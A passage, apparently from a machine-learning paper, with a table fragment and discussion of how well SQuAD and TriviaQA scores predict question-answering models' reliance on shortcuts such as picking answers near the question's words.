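| SearchQA | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Natural Questions | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.11 | −0.47 |

Models that did well on SQuAD also tended to rely less on shortcuts overall, which supports the second reading. But this correlation comes largely from one shortcut, choosing an answer close to the question's words in the passage. SQuAD scores are much less informative about the other two shortcuts in the table, and the model that looks most robust on Natural Questions or NewsQA can rely on shortcuts 23% more on average than the best choice.

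A different dataset isn't necessarily a better test of shortcut use. When Štefánik and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large separately on different question-answering datasets, the TriviaQA model relied on SQuAD's shortcuts almost five times as much as the SQuAD model did, even though TriviaQA scores best predicted which models avoided those shortcuts.
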